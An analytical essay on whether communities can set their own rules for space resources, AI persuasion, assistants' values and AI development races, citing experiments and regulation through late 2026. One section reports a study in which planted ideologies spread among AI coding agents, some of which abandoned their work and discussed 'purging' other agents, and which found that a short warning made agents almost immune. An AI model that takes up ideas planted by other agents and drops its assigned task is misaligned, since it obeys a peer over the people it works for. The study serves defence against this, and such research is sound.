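Countries already share satellite radio frequencies and their associated orbits under detailed rules, coordinated by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The ITU's constitution calls these limited natural resources and requires equitable access. In practice, the ITU mostly gives priority to whoever files first. It also reserves capacity for every country in certain frequency bands, mainly for satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of that orbit above their own territory, but other countries rejected the claim.

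AI has now created demand for a different kind of satellite, the orbital data centre, which would run AI on solar power without local water or a grid connection. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, to approve up to one million of them. The FCC (2026) quoted the company's description of the plan as a first step towards a civilization that "can harness the Sun's full power". SpaceX told the agency in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the system would meet surging demand for AI computing.

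The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, about 17,000 satellites were then operating, so Starmind would multiply the number almost sixty-fold. The approval covers only radio links for backup and emergencies, since the satellites will mostly communicate by laser. SpaceX must also submit more documents before it can use some of the higher orbits.

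*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the planned total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. This matches the ITU's schedule, which is meant to stop operators from reserving spectrum for "paper satellites" they never launch. The schedule still lets a company keep its reservation for seven years with nothing in orbit.

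Other companies have plans too. Shi and Christensen collected the planned numbers in the table for the Secure World Foundation in *To ODC or not to ODC* (2026). The launch counts run to the end of July and come from newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026).

| Company | Country | Satellites planned | Launched by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | United States | 1,000,000 | 0 |
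| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 | 1 |
| Blue Origin | United States | 51,600 | 0 |
| Cowboy Space | United States | 20,000 | 0 |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 2,800 | 12 |

Thirteen satellites are too few to amount to a rush to claim orbit. SpaceX told investors that it might begin deployment as early as 2028, but that the technology was unproven and might not be profitable. The filings are better evidence of how companies are positioning themselves than of how much computing they will put in orbit.

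If the companies do build these constellations, rules designed for single satellites may fail. Shi and Christensen warn that small risks add up across a large fleet. If 99 percent of a million satellites left orbit safely at the end of their lives, 10,000 dead ones would remain. A one-in-a-thousand collision risk for each satellite would mean about a thousand collisions. SpaceX has promised to test satellites in low orbits before raising them, which should help. But many of the companies want similar orbits that keep their satellites in nearly constant sunlight. Existing procedures may not address physical crowding because they deal mainly with radio interference.

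The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to reject the plan. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, although the astronomers had argued that no other licensing agency could consider their concerns. So a national agency approved satellites that people everywhere would see in the night sky, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether people should have to see them. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* raises a further concern, that orbital AI could exclude poorer countries altogether.

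Local decisions on Earth may add to the pressure. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. Each community made a legitimate choice about its own land and electricity, but if the computing moves to orbit, some of the burden will fall on people who could not vote on those proposals.

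### Six rules for sharing

Suppose three communities want the same asteroid belt. Community A has 10 million people and a five-year head start over Community B, which has 90 million. Community C has 900 million people and no space programme. The shares below are illustrative and use the earlier calculation for the race between A and B.

| Rule | A | B | C | Value it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
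| First come, first served | 97% | 3% | 0% | Reward for initiative and effort |
| Equal shares per person | 1% | 9% | 90% | Equal worth of persons |
| Equal shares per community | 33% | 33% | 33% | Equal standing of communities |
| Auction | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | Use by whoever will pay most |
| Common ownership | No private share | No private share | No private share | Joint stewardship and shared benefit |
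| Delay | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Caution, and fairness to later people |

Exploration needs funding, and a first-come, first-served rule gives people a reason to provide it. But it is hard to believe that a five-year lead in AI earns a community a permanent right to 97 percent of an asteroid belt, particularly when its AI does most of the work.

Equal shares avoid this problem, but their size depends on who or what is counted. Under equal shares per person, a community could gain resources as well as votes by copying digital minds. Under equal shares per community, A could split into ten towns and raise its share from 33 to 83 percent. Either rule would need a common definition of a person or a community, and many localists would rather leave that value question open.

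An auction can give one party the use of a resource and others the proceeds. A might win every auction because it is richest, but if the proceeds were divided equally per person, C would receive 90 percent of them because it has 90 percent of the people. Selling too early is risky. Almost nobody can use an asteroid today, so a buyer who correctly foresaw automated mining could acquire a great deal for very little. Leases that expire after, say, twenty years would limit the loss from setting the price too low.

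Common ownership has a precedent in the deep seabed, which the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats as the common heritage of mankind. An international authority controls mining there on behalf of all countries. The United States never ratified the convention and has its own law for licensing seabed miners, which shows how a powerful outsider can weaken such a regime. Even a regime that included every country would have to decide how much to extract and how to spend the revenue.

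Delay has worked fairly well in Antarctica, where a 1959 treaty froze territorial claims and a later protocol banned mining. For space, Forethought suggests bans, a requirement for multilateral approval, or agreements that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 percent the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Such rules could be explicitly temporary, like the interim agreements that created the satellite organisation Intelsat. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States, and talks on permanent terms began five years later.

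However, a delay favors some claimants over others. In the example, a five-year pause that let B prepare while A stood still would change their split from 97–3 to 50–50. A would probably ask for something in return.

Countries have a reason to negotiate over how to share space while nobody knows who will lead. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with 97 percent or 3 percent of the resources, and each doubling of a country's share is worth as much to it as the last. Each would then value the gamble about as much as a guaranteed 17 percent, so both should prefer an equal split. Once one of them knows that it will win, it no longer has this reason to share. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that agreement may be easiest on questions that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. But diplomats have little reason to spend time on a problem they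 expect to be centuries away.

### Would space give every community its own territory?

Space seems to offer the empty frontier that Alexander's Archipelago needs. A strict religious order could settle one asteroid and libertarians could settle another, and neither would have to vote on the other's schools.

Space would have enough resources for everyone. If the Sun's output were divided equally among the 8 billion people now alive, each would have more than 2,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. A community could live very comfortably on a tiny fraction of one person's share. So the conflict would be less about need than about relative power, which can't increase for everyone at once, however abundant resources are.

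The localist picture also depends on the territory already being divided. The Outer Space Treaty gives nobody the right to hand out asteroids as national territory, so the communities would have to agree on one of the rules above, or on a mixture, before they could separate. They would also need a way to enforce it. Otherwise, the community that valued expansion most could take the empty plots first and then look for reasons to take the occupied ones.

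Even a peaceful space settlement could frighten its neighbours, because if it can move asteroids to mine them, it could also aim one at somebody. In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely. Settlers would grow apart biologically and culturally, and distance would prevent any central authority from keeping the peace, so each civilization might have reason to strike first. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and says that delaying settlement because of such fears would be more dangerous.

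A community that grew slowly could keep its way of life beside one that grew fast if star systems are easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively think they are, though they know of no standard analysis of the question. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances, and a cloud of dust around the system could destroy ships arriving near the speed of light. This advantage for defenders would be very good for localism between the stars, but it would offer less protection to settlements within the solar system because they are much closer together.

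Strong defences would also protect the first division of territory, however unfair, and prevent outsiders from stopping a community that abused its own members. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a settler there who asked Earth for help would wait over eight years for a reply. Even in the solar system, leaving an asteroid would require a ship, and the people who control the ships may also control the air supply. A distant settlement would need one of Alexander's embassies from its first day, so the founders would have to agree to bring it with them.

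## Can a community keep out persuasion from elsewhere?

Distance protects a space settlement from armies much better than from messages. A radio signal from Earth reaches the asteroid belt within an hour, and the settlers who receive it may depend on AI systems that somebody else designed. Outside persuasion can reach communities on Earth far more easily.

Localism assumes that a community's values are in some sense its own. Suppose a town votes every year on whether to keep human teachers, and a company that sells AI tutors wants the town to replace them. The company could have a chatbot talk to every parent in the week before the vote. If the parents then chose AI tutors, the town would formally have settled the question for itself, but the result might have depended mainly on which side had the more persuasive chatbot.

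A localist can't object to all outside influence. Most communities got their religion and much of their politics from outsiders, and Nozick's framework allows missionaries. But a human missionary has to learn the language and knock on one door at a time, and AI could remove those limits.

Outside influence can come from a deliberate campaign, like the tutoring company's. It can also come from AI assistants built elsewhere, which may bring their makers' values into everyday conversations about homework or divorce even though nobody is running a campaign. As communities give more work to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, ideas may also spread from one agent to another without persuading any humans.

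### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 typed conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

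AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. It beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
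| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Before their second attempt, they had another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner's claims were false. So a town can't assume that its members will listen to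 the company's chatbot and reject the bad arguments.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

A campaign may not need a leading company's best model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 responses in total, in which British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. In one test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Tailoring messages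 to the individual added less than a point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy.

Cheap persuasion could also help the town, which could train its own model to argue for human teachers. Nobody knows how far the two models would cancel each other out, because each participant in these conversations heard from only one side. If the town and the company relied on the same supplier, it could favour one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, so those companies could keep a great deal of influence even if everyone had equal access.

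### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. They hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a longer period than earlier studies of AI conversations.

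The timing of a campaign could therefore matter a lot. Suppose the town has 100,000 voters, of whom 54,000 want to keep human teachers and 46,000 don't. The company has to change 4,001 minds to win. In the experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a position supported it immediately after talking with an AI. At that rate, about 8,300 conversations on the day before the vote would be enough. If conversions faded as much as the average effect did, about 7 percent would remain months later, and the company would fall just short even after talking to all 54,000.

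These figures may overstate the company's influence, because some of the 48 percent might have changed their minds anyway. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid surveys, and few parents would spend 14 minutes with a stranger's chatbot. But a person might talk with the same assistant every day for years, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would persuade people further or whether people would get used to them. The experiments also measured opinions about policies, which may change more easily than a religious faith or a community's founding ideals. And a lasting change in a population depends partly on what people tell one another afterwards, which an experiment on separate individuals can't measure.

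The town could use the fading without restricting anyone's speech. If a change to its charter needed two votes a year apart, the company would have to win twice, and residents would have time to check its claims in between.

### Whose values does an assistant carry?

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese-built models, like American ones, answer questions about moral values more like Americans than like Chinese people. The study gave two standard surveys to ten models from each country and compared their answers with those of more than 6,000 Chinese and American people. On one survey, the Chinese models leaned slightly less toward American answers, but the difference was only about a tenth as large as the overall tilt. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also made little difference.

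The comparison is imperfect because, on one survey, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people. But every model's answers leaned towards the Americans' more strongly than that average did, and the second survey did not have this problem.

A model's origin seems to matter more when the questions are political. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models 145 political questions and found that those from China refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers than the others. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions, so technical differences probably don't explain all of it. They caution that they haven't shown that government regulation caused it.

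A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Testers at NIST, the US government's standards agency, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of a set of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English. NIST belongs to a rival government, so an independent test would be more convincing.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. How favorably the models described these figures varied with region of origin and language, but American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values. A town that chooses a foreign assistant may therefore be importing the outlook of the company that made it more than that of the company's country.

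*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found no national loyalty in whom models help to gain power. The researchers sent 24 models, half American and half Chinese, requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and varied the nationalities involved. Models from both countries leaned slightly towards helping others take power from the United States and against helping Americans take power from others. In requests that set the American side against the Chinese side, reversing the roles changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

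These results suggest that a community may struggle to protect its values by building its own assistant. Chinese companies have far more money and data than a town, yet their models still answer moral surveys like Americans, perhaps because developers everywhere train on much of the same text. The community customization that Leibo and colleagues recommend would probably require more than instructing a model to behave like a local. However, all these studies measured what models say, so they don't show that people who use the models come to share the values expressed in those answers.

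### Ideas that spread among AI agents

A town could block every foreign broadcast and still let its AI agents exchange messages with agents elsewhere. If the town's agents handled its budget or taught its children, and those messages changed their goals, the change could affect the town before any resident had heard the idea behind it.

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether ideas can spread in this way. They planted an ideology in one of six agents assigned to write software together. Some ideologies were harmless, such as devotion to whales. Others called for the supremacy of AI over humans, or of China, the United States or Germany over other countries. An automated search had refined the wording over many rounds to make it more contagious. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the ideology in its own memory file.

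The results depended heavily on the model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash adopted both harmful and harmless ideologies, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted only the harmless ones. Some converted Gemini agents abandoned their work and discussed how to "purge" colleagues who hadn't joined them. The research came partly from Anthropic, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat it.

Ideas often changed as agents passed them on. In a chain of ten meetings, a message about AI's dependence on American technology turned into a note about a common type of computer and its operating system. The search eventually found versions that kept their content, many of them because they included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

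A one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas was enough to make agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents persuaded converted agents to give up the idea. On a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers searched for ideas that spread well through posts alone and found none. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful.

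A rough calculation shows what share of agents would need the warning. In tests with ideas that told agents to carry out a particular action, an agent that had copied the idea into its core instructions passed it on in about 55 percent of meetings. If each such agent met three others, it would convert 1.65 on average, and the idea would spread. If at least 40 percent of agents had an effective warning, the average would fall below one and the idea would die out. If each agent met ten others, about 82 percent would need the warning. The calculation assumes that agents meet at random, which real agents won't do.

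A town can also protect its own agents whatever its neighbours do, so this danger does not yet require a common rule. That could change if someone found ideas that the warnings failed to stop.

### The conflict with exit

A community that controls all incoming information can keep out a tutoring company's chatbot, but it can also prevent members from learning that they could leave. The option to leave then protects nobody, because people can't choose a place they have never heard of. If the community controls nothing, outsiders may gradually remake it until the people who valued its way of life have nowhere to go. Either way, many communities may still exist, but their members have lost much of what localism was meant to give them.

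AI makes the problem worse by making censorship easier. Human censors needed enough staff to read the mail, while an AI filter could read everything. An AI assistant could also steer people away from a subject without their noticing. For example, if a parent asked about schools in other communities, the assistant might describe good schools nearby instead.

Alexander's UniGov tries to avoid both dangers by blocking unwanted media and sending every child a teacher who describes the other communities. But the community decides what is unwanted, and a member may want to hear what the majority has blocked. A better rule would let a community block unsolicited contact from outsiders, such as chatbots and advertising, but would not let it stop adults from searching for information about life elsewhere.

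The search would have to be private. In 1962, the US Congress told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), partly because people would hesitate to ask the government for such material. A member who has to ask the community's own assistant about leaving might hesitate for a similar reason. The guaranteed channel would therefore need equipment that the community doesn't control, such as a terminal in one of Alexander's embassies.

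Outsiders could abuse this channel as well. If a highly persuasive AI answered the questions, the embassy would become a recruiting office with special access to every community. The embassy could be limited to practical facts, such as where other communities are, whom they accept and who pays for the journey. Even a list of facts can mislead by what it leaves out, so the home community should be allowed to add its own reply.

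### Labels, warnings and local models

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

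Labels may still be worth having, since people can reasonably want to know what they are talking to, but the town shouldn't expect them to weaken the company's campaign much. However, the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about three points, and it used the flattering label "expert AI model".

A warning about bias does more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, and tried to correct it. Telling people beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced the change in their beliefs by 28 percent. Those who were warned argued back more and trusted AI less afterwards, but ChatGPT still had most of its persuasive effect.

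The same result shows how a community's leaders could misuse warnings. ChatGPT had been told to be truthful and was defending the experts' view, so the warning made people less receptive to information that was probably correct. Leaders could protect their own mistakes from correction by telling members that every foreign assistant is hostile.

Locally run models would give a community more control than labels or warnings. If the town runs a model on its own computers, a foreign company can't change the model's behaviour overnight or collect residents' conversations. But the model would keep the values it came with, and whoever manages the computers would control it. That manager might be a school board that answers to parents, or a ruler who doesn't want anyone to ask it about leaving the community. A local model is therefore safest when residents are also allowed to use others.

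### What existing rules prohibit

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

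The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that openly gave parents forty accurate facts in favour of AI tutors, although that is close to the most persuasive method in the experiments. A chatbot that pretended to be another parent would be easier to call deceptive, but someone would still have to show significant harm, and the town and the company disagree about whether replacing the town's teachers would be a harm. The ban works best for harms that almost everyone recognizes, such as financial ruin or injury.

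Other rules depend on who is speaking. An EU regulation bars sponsors from outside the Union from buying political advertisements in the three months before an election. The rule does not require anyone to judge which arguments are manipulative, and the three-month period is consistent with research on how persuasion fades. But it may not cover an AI assistant that favours one side when nobody has paid for an advertisement.

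China regulates content much more broadly. Haslett and colleagues note that its government requires models developed there to embed socialist values. Such a rule could protect a community's chosen way of life, but it also lets the government decide which alternatives people hear about. The refusals that Pan and Xu recorded are what one would expect if the government were doing this, but they don't prove the cause.

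### The free-speech objection

Many people would object to giving any authority the power to restrict persuasion. In 1835, American abolitionists mailed many antislavery pamphlets to the South. A mob in Charleston seized them from the post office and burned them, and the Postmaster General let southern postmasters refuse to deliver more. White southerners called the pamphlets dangerous outside interference. A general right to keep out foreign persuasion would have supported their position, and the enslaved people, who had the most at stake, had no say in the decision.

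A worldwide limit on persuasion could be even worse than a local one. If one community wrongly bans an argument, people elsewhere can still make it and perhaps show that it was right, but a mistaken worldwide ban would make the argument illegal everywhere. Governments would also be tempted to call their critics manipulative.

International law already reflects much of this objection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas "regardless of frontiers". It allows restrictions for a few purposes, including public order, and requires its members to prohibit propaganda for war. The United States joined with a reservation that puts its own speech protections first, so even that narrow ban doesn't fully bind every member.

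One reply is that free-speech principles developed for human speakers, who get tired and can talk to only a few people at a time. This supports limiting unsolicited automated messages, as many countries do with automated phone calls, but not banning AI-written arguments, because a listener may want to hear a good argument whoever or whatever produced it. The free-speech objection is much weaker against a rule on deception, since an abolitionist could have signed every pamphlet and the tutoring company can make its whole case without pretending to be a neighbour.

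### A narrow common rule

A shared rule against covert persuasion campaigns seems justified, because the targeted community usually can't enforce its own rule alone. If a company runs a chatbot from another country, a town can fine the company only if it has property or staff within the town's reach. Under a shared rule, each community would have to stop organisations on its territory from using false identities to influence another community's members. The rule would cover false claims about who is speaking and on whose behalf, and leave the truth of most arguments to public debate.

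Every community also has to give its members private access to information about other communities, because a community that wants to trap its members is the least likely to do so voluntarily. Companies that supply assistants abroad could have a related duty to disclose any instructions to favour or avoid political positions, though this would not reveal values that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it.

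Communities could then differ in how much foreign advertising they accept, whether chatbots may canvass before a vote, and which assistants their schools use. One might welcome all missionaries, human or AI, while another might allow only messages its members had asked for. Stricter common limits would be easier to defend if experiments showed that repeated conversations with AI produce large and lasting changes, but an effect of 1.9 points after several months is a weak reason to keep out ideas from elsewhere.

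Even the narrow rule would be hard to apply to governments. Some run covert campaigns abroad, and they would have to police their own intelligence services to protect the foreigners those services target.

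## Can the rules for developing AI differ from place to place?

Common rules on persuasion, weapons or asteroids depend on governments to enforce them, and advanced AI may change which governments can do so. A country with much better AI than its neighbours could launch the first asteroid-mining robots, supply the assistants that other countries' children talk to, and run most of the world's digital minds under its own laws. It might settle these questions in practice before other communities had used their right to decide them.

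*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the debate over whether the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. Some writers think it could. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could disarm its nuclear rivals, because they would have countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to copy a breakthrough before it gave anyone a lasting advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that the developers could lose control of the AI and leave no community in charge, a danger that earlier arms races lacked. A town that bans reckless AI development at home is still exposed to both a takeover and a loss of control that begin elsewhere.

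### A model of the race

Without a common rule, developers might not be careful, even though they would suffer from a disaster too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to explain why.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

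Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, so the cut also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

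The next table uses the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive for three states of knowledge, with μ set to 1. At that value, the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
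| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. (Extra teams can reduce it when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win.)

Surprisingly, disaster is least likely in the model when the teams don't know any team's capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If the lead is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the lead is 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind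 the strongest closed American ones. In the model, a race that close is dangerous.

Publishing how close rival AI companies are to each other could encourage them to cut corners, which is a problem for people who want these companies to be more open. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. A common rule might work best if it revealed whether each developer complies, and as little as possible about how capable its systems are.

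Enmity, written e in the model, measures what a team loses when a rival succeeds, so it covers the fear of having to live by someone else's values as well as hatred. Communities that disagree deeply have more reason to race if the winner will settle everyone's value questions. A believable promise to leave the losers alone would lower e. In the model, with five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', lowering e from 1 to 0.2 would cut the chance of disaster from 80 percent to zero. Localism could therefore make the race safer if the winner could be held to the promise.

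The model makes some strong assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, as if all suffered equally. A company that expected most of the damage to fall on foreigners would have less reason to be careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice, although a game is much simpler than running a company.

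Others question whether countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, as is usually assumed, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race makes both sides less safe, that its winner may gain less than people expect, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, a country could have selfish reasons to slow down even without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint might push it into racing.

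### What one careful company can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare restraint by one company with a rule for all. In the example, three companies in one country move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company is better prepared for each dangerous stage. But each company counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds, and arriving early improves its odds of leading the market. As a result, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much risk as would justify the same delay under a rule for all three.

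| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common rule's pace, and the others respond | varies by company | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

When only one of the three companies adopts the careful pace, it achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that would come from all three adopting it. Its rivals slow down somewhat but keep racing.

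The 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figure were 25 percent, the common rule would lower it to about 4 percent. With a starting figure below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce a race at the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though these are for AI catastrophe in general rather than for a full-speed race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, so a purely national rule might achieve less than the table suggests.

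### How strict rules can spread

Competition doesn't always favour the laxest rules. If a large market adopts a strict rule, companies may follow it everywhere because they prefer to make one version of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because EU rules often become standards for the rest of the world. For example, after the EU required a common charging socket for phones, Apple changed the iPhone's socket worldwide.

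Suppose an AI company has 200 million users outside the market that has a strict rule. Following the rule costs $1 per user a year, and maintaining a separate, laxer version would cost $250 million a year. The company gives everyone the strict version because that adds only $200 million a year. If the rule cost $2 per user, a separate version would be cheaper, and the company would follow the rule only where it is required.

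Rules about training should spread more easily than rules about use. Training a large model is very expensive, so a company has good reason to do it once and satisfy its strictest big market. But the company can easily make the finished model refuse certain requests in one country and answer them in another. This would suit a localist, because differences between communities are most dangerous when they affect training.

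The Brussels effect has limits. A company can stay out of the strict market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company can also keep its most capable model solely for its own research, where rules for products don't apply. Armies don't need access to the European market, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. People outside the EU also have no vote on its rules, so the Brussels effect can replace a race to the bottom with a common rule that most of the people living under it had no part in choosing.

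### The law at the end of 2026

The AI Act gives the EU the widest binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order changes to it, and restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

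Few other places have followed this approach closely. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, while Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance and public disclosure, with no penalties for companies. Singapore mostly uses non-binding frameworks, and Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators. The United States has no comprehensive federal law, so many of its binding rules come from the states.

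American states are already trying different rules for the same developers. California's law on the most powerful models took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to CCIA, a trade group that wants a single national standard. CCIA also claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumptions about faster AI adoption.

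Federal attempts to override state laws, known as pre-emption, have had little success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the administration's later moves, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, were not statutes either. The pressure may still have had some effect, since Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

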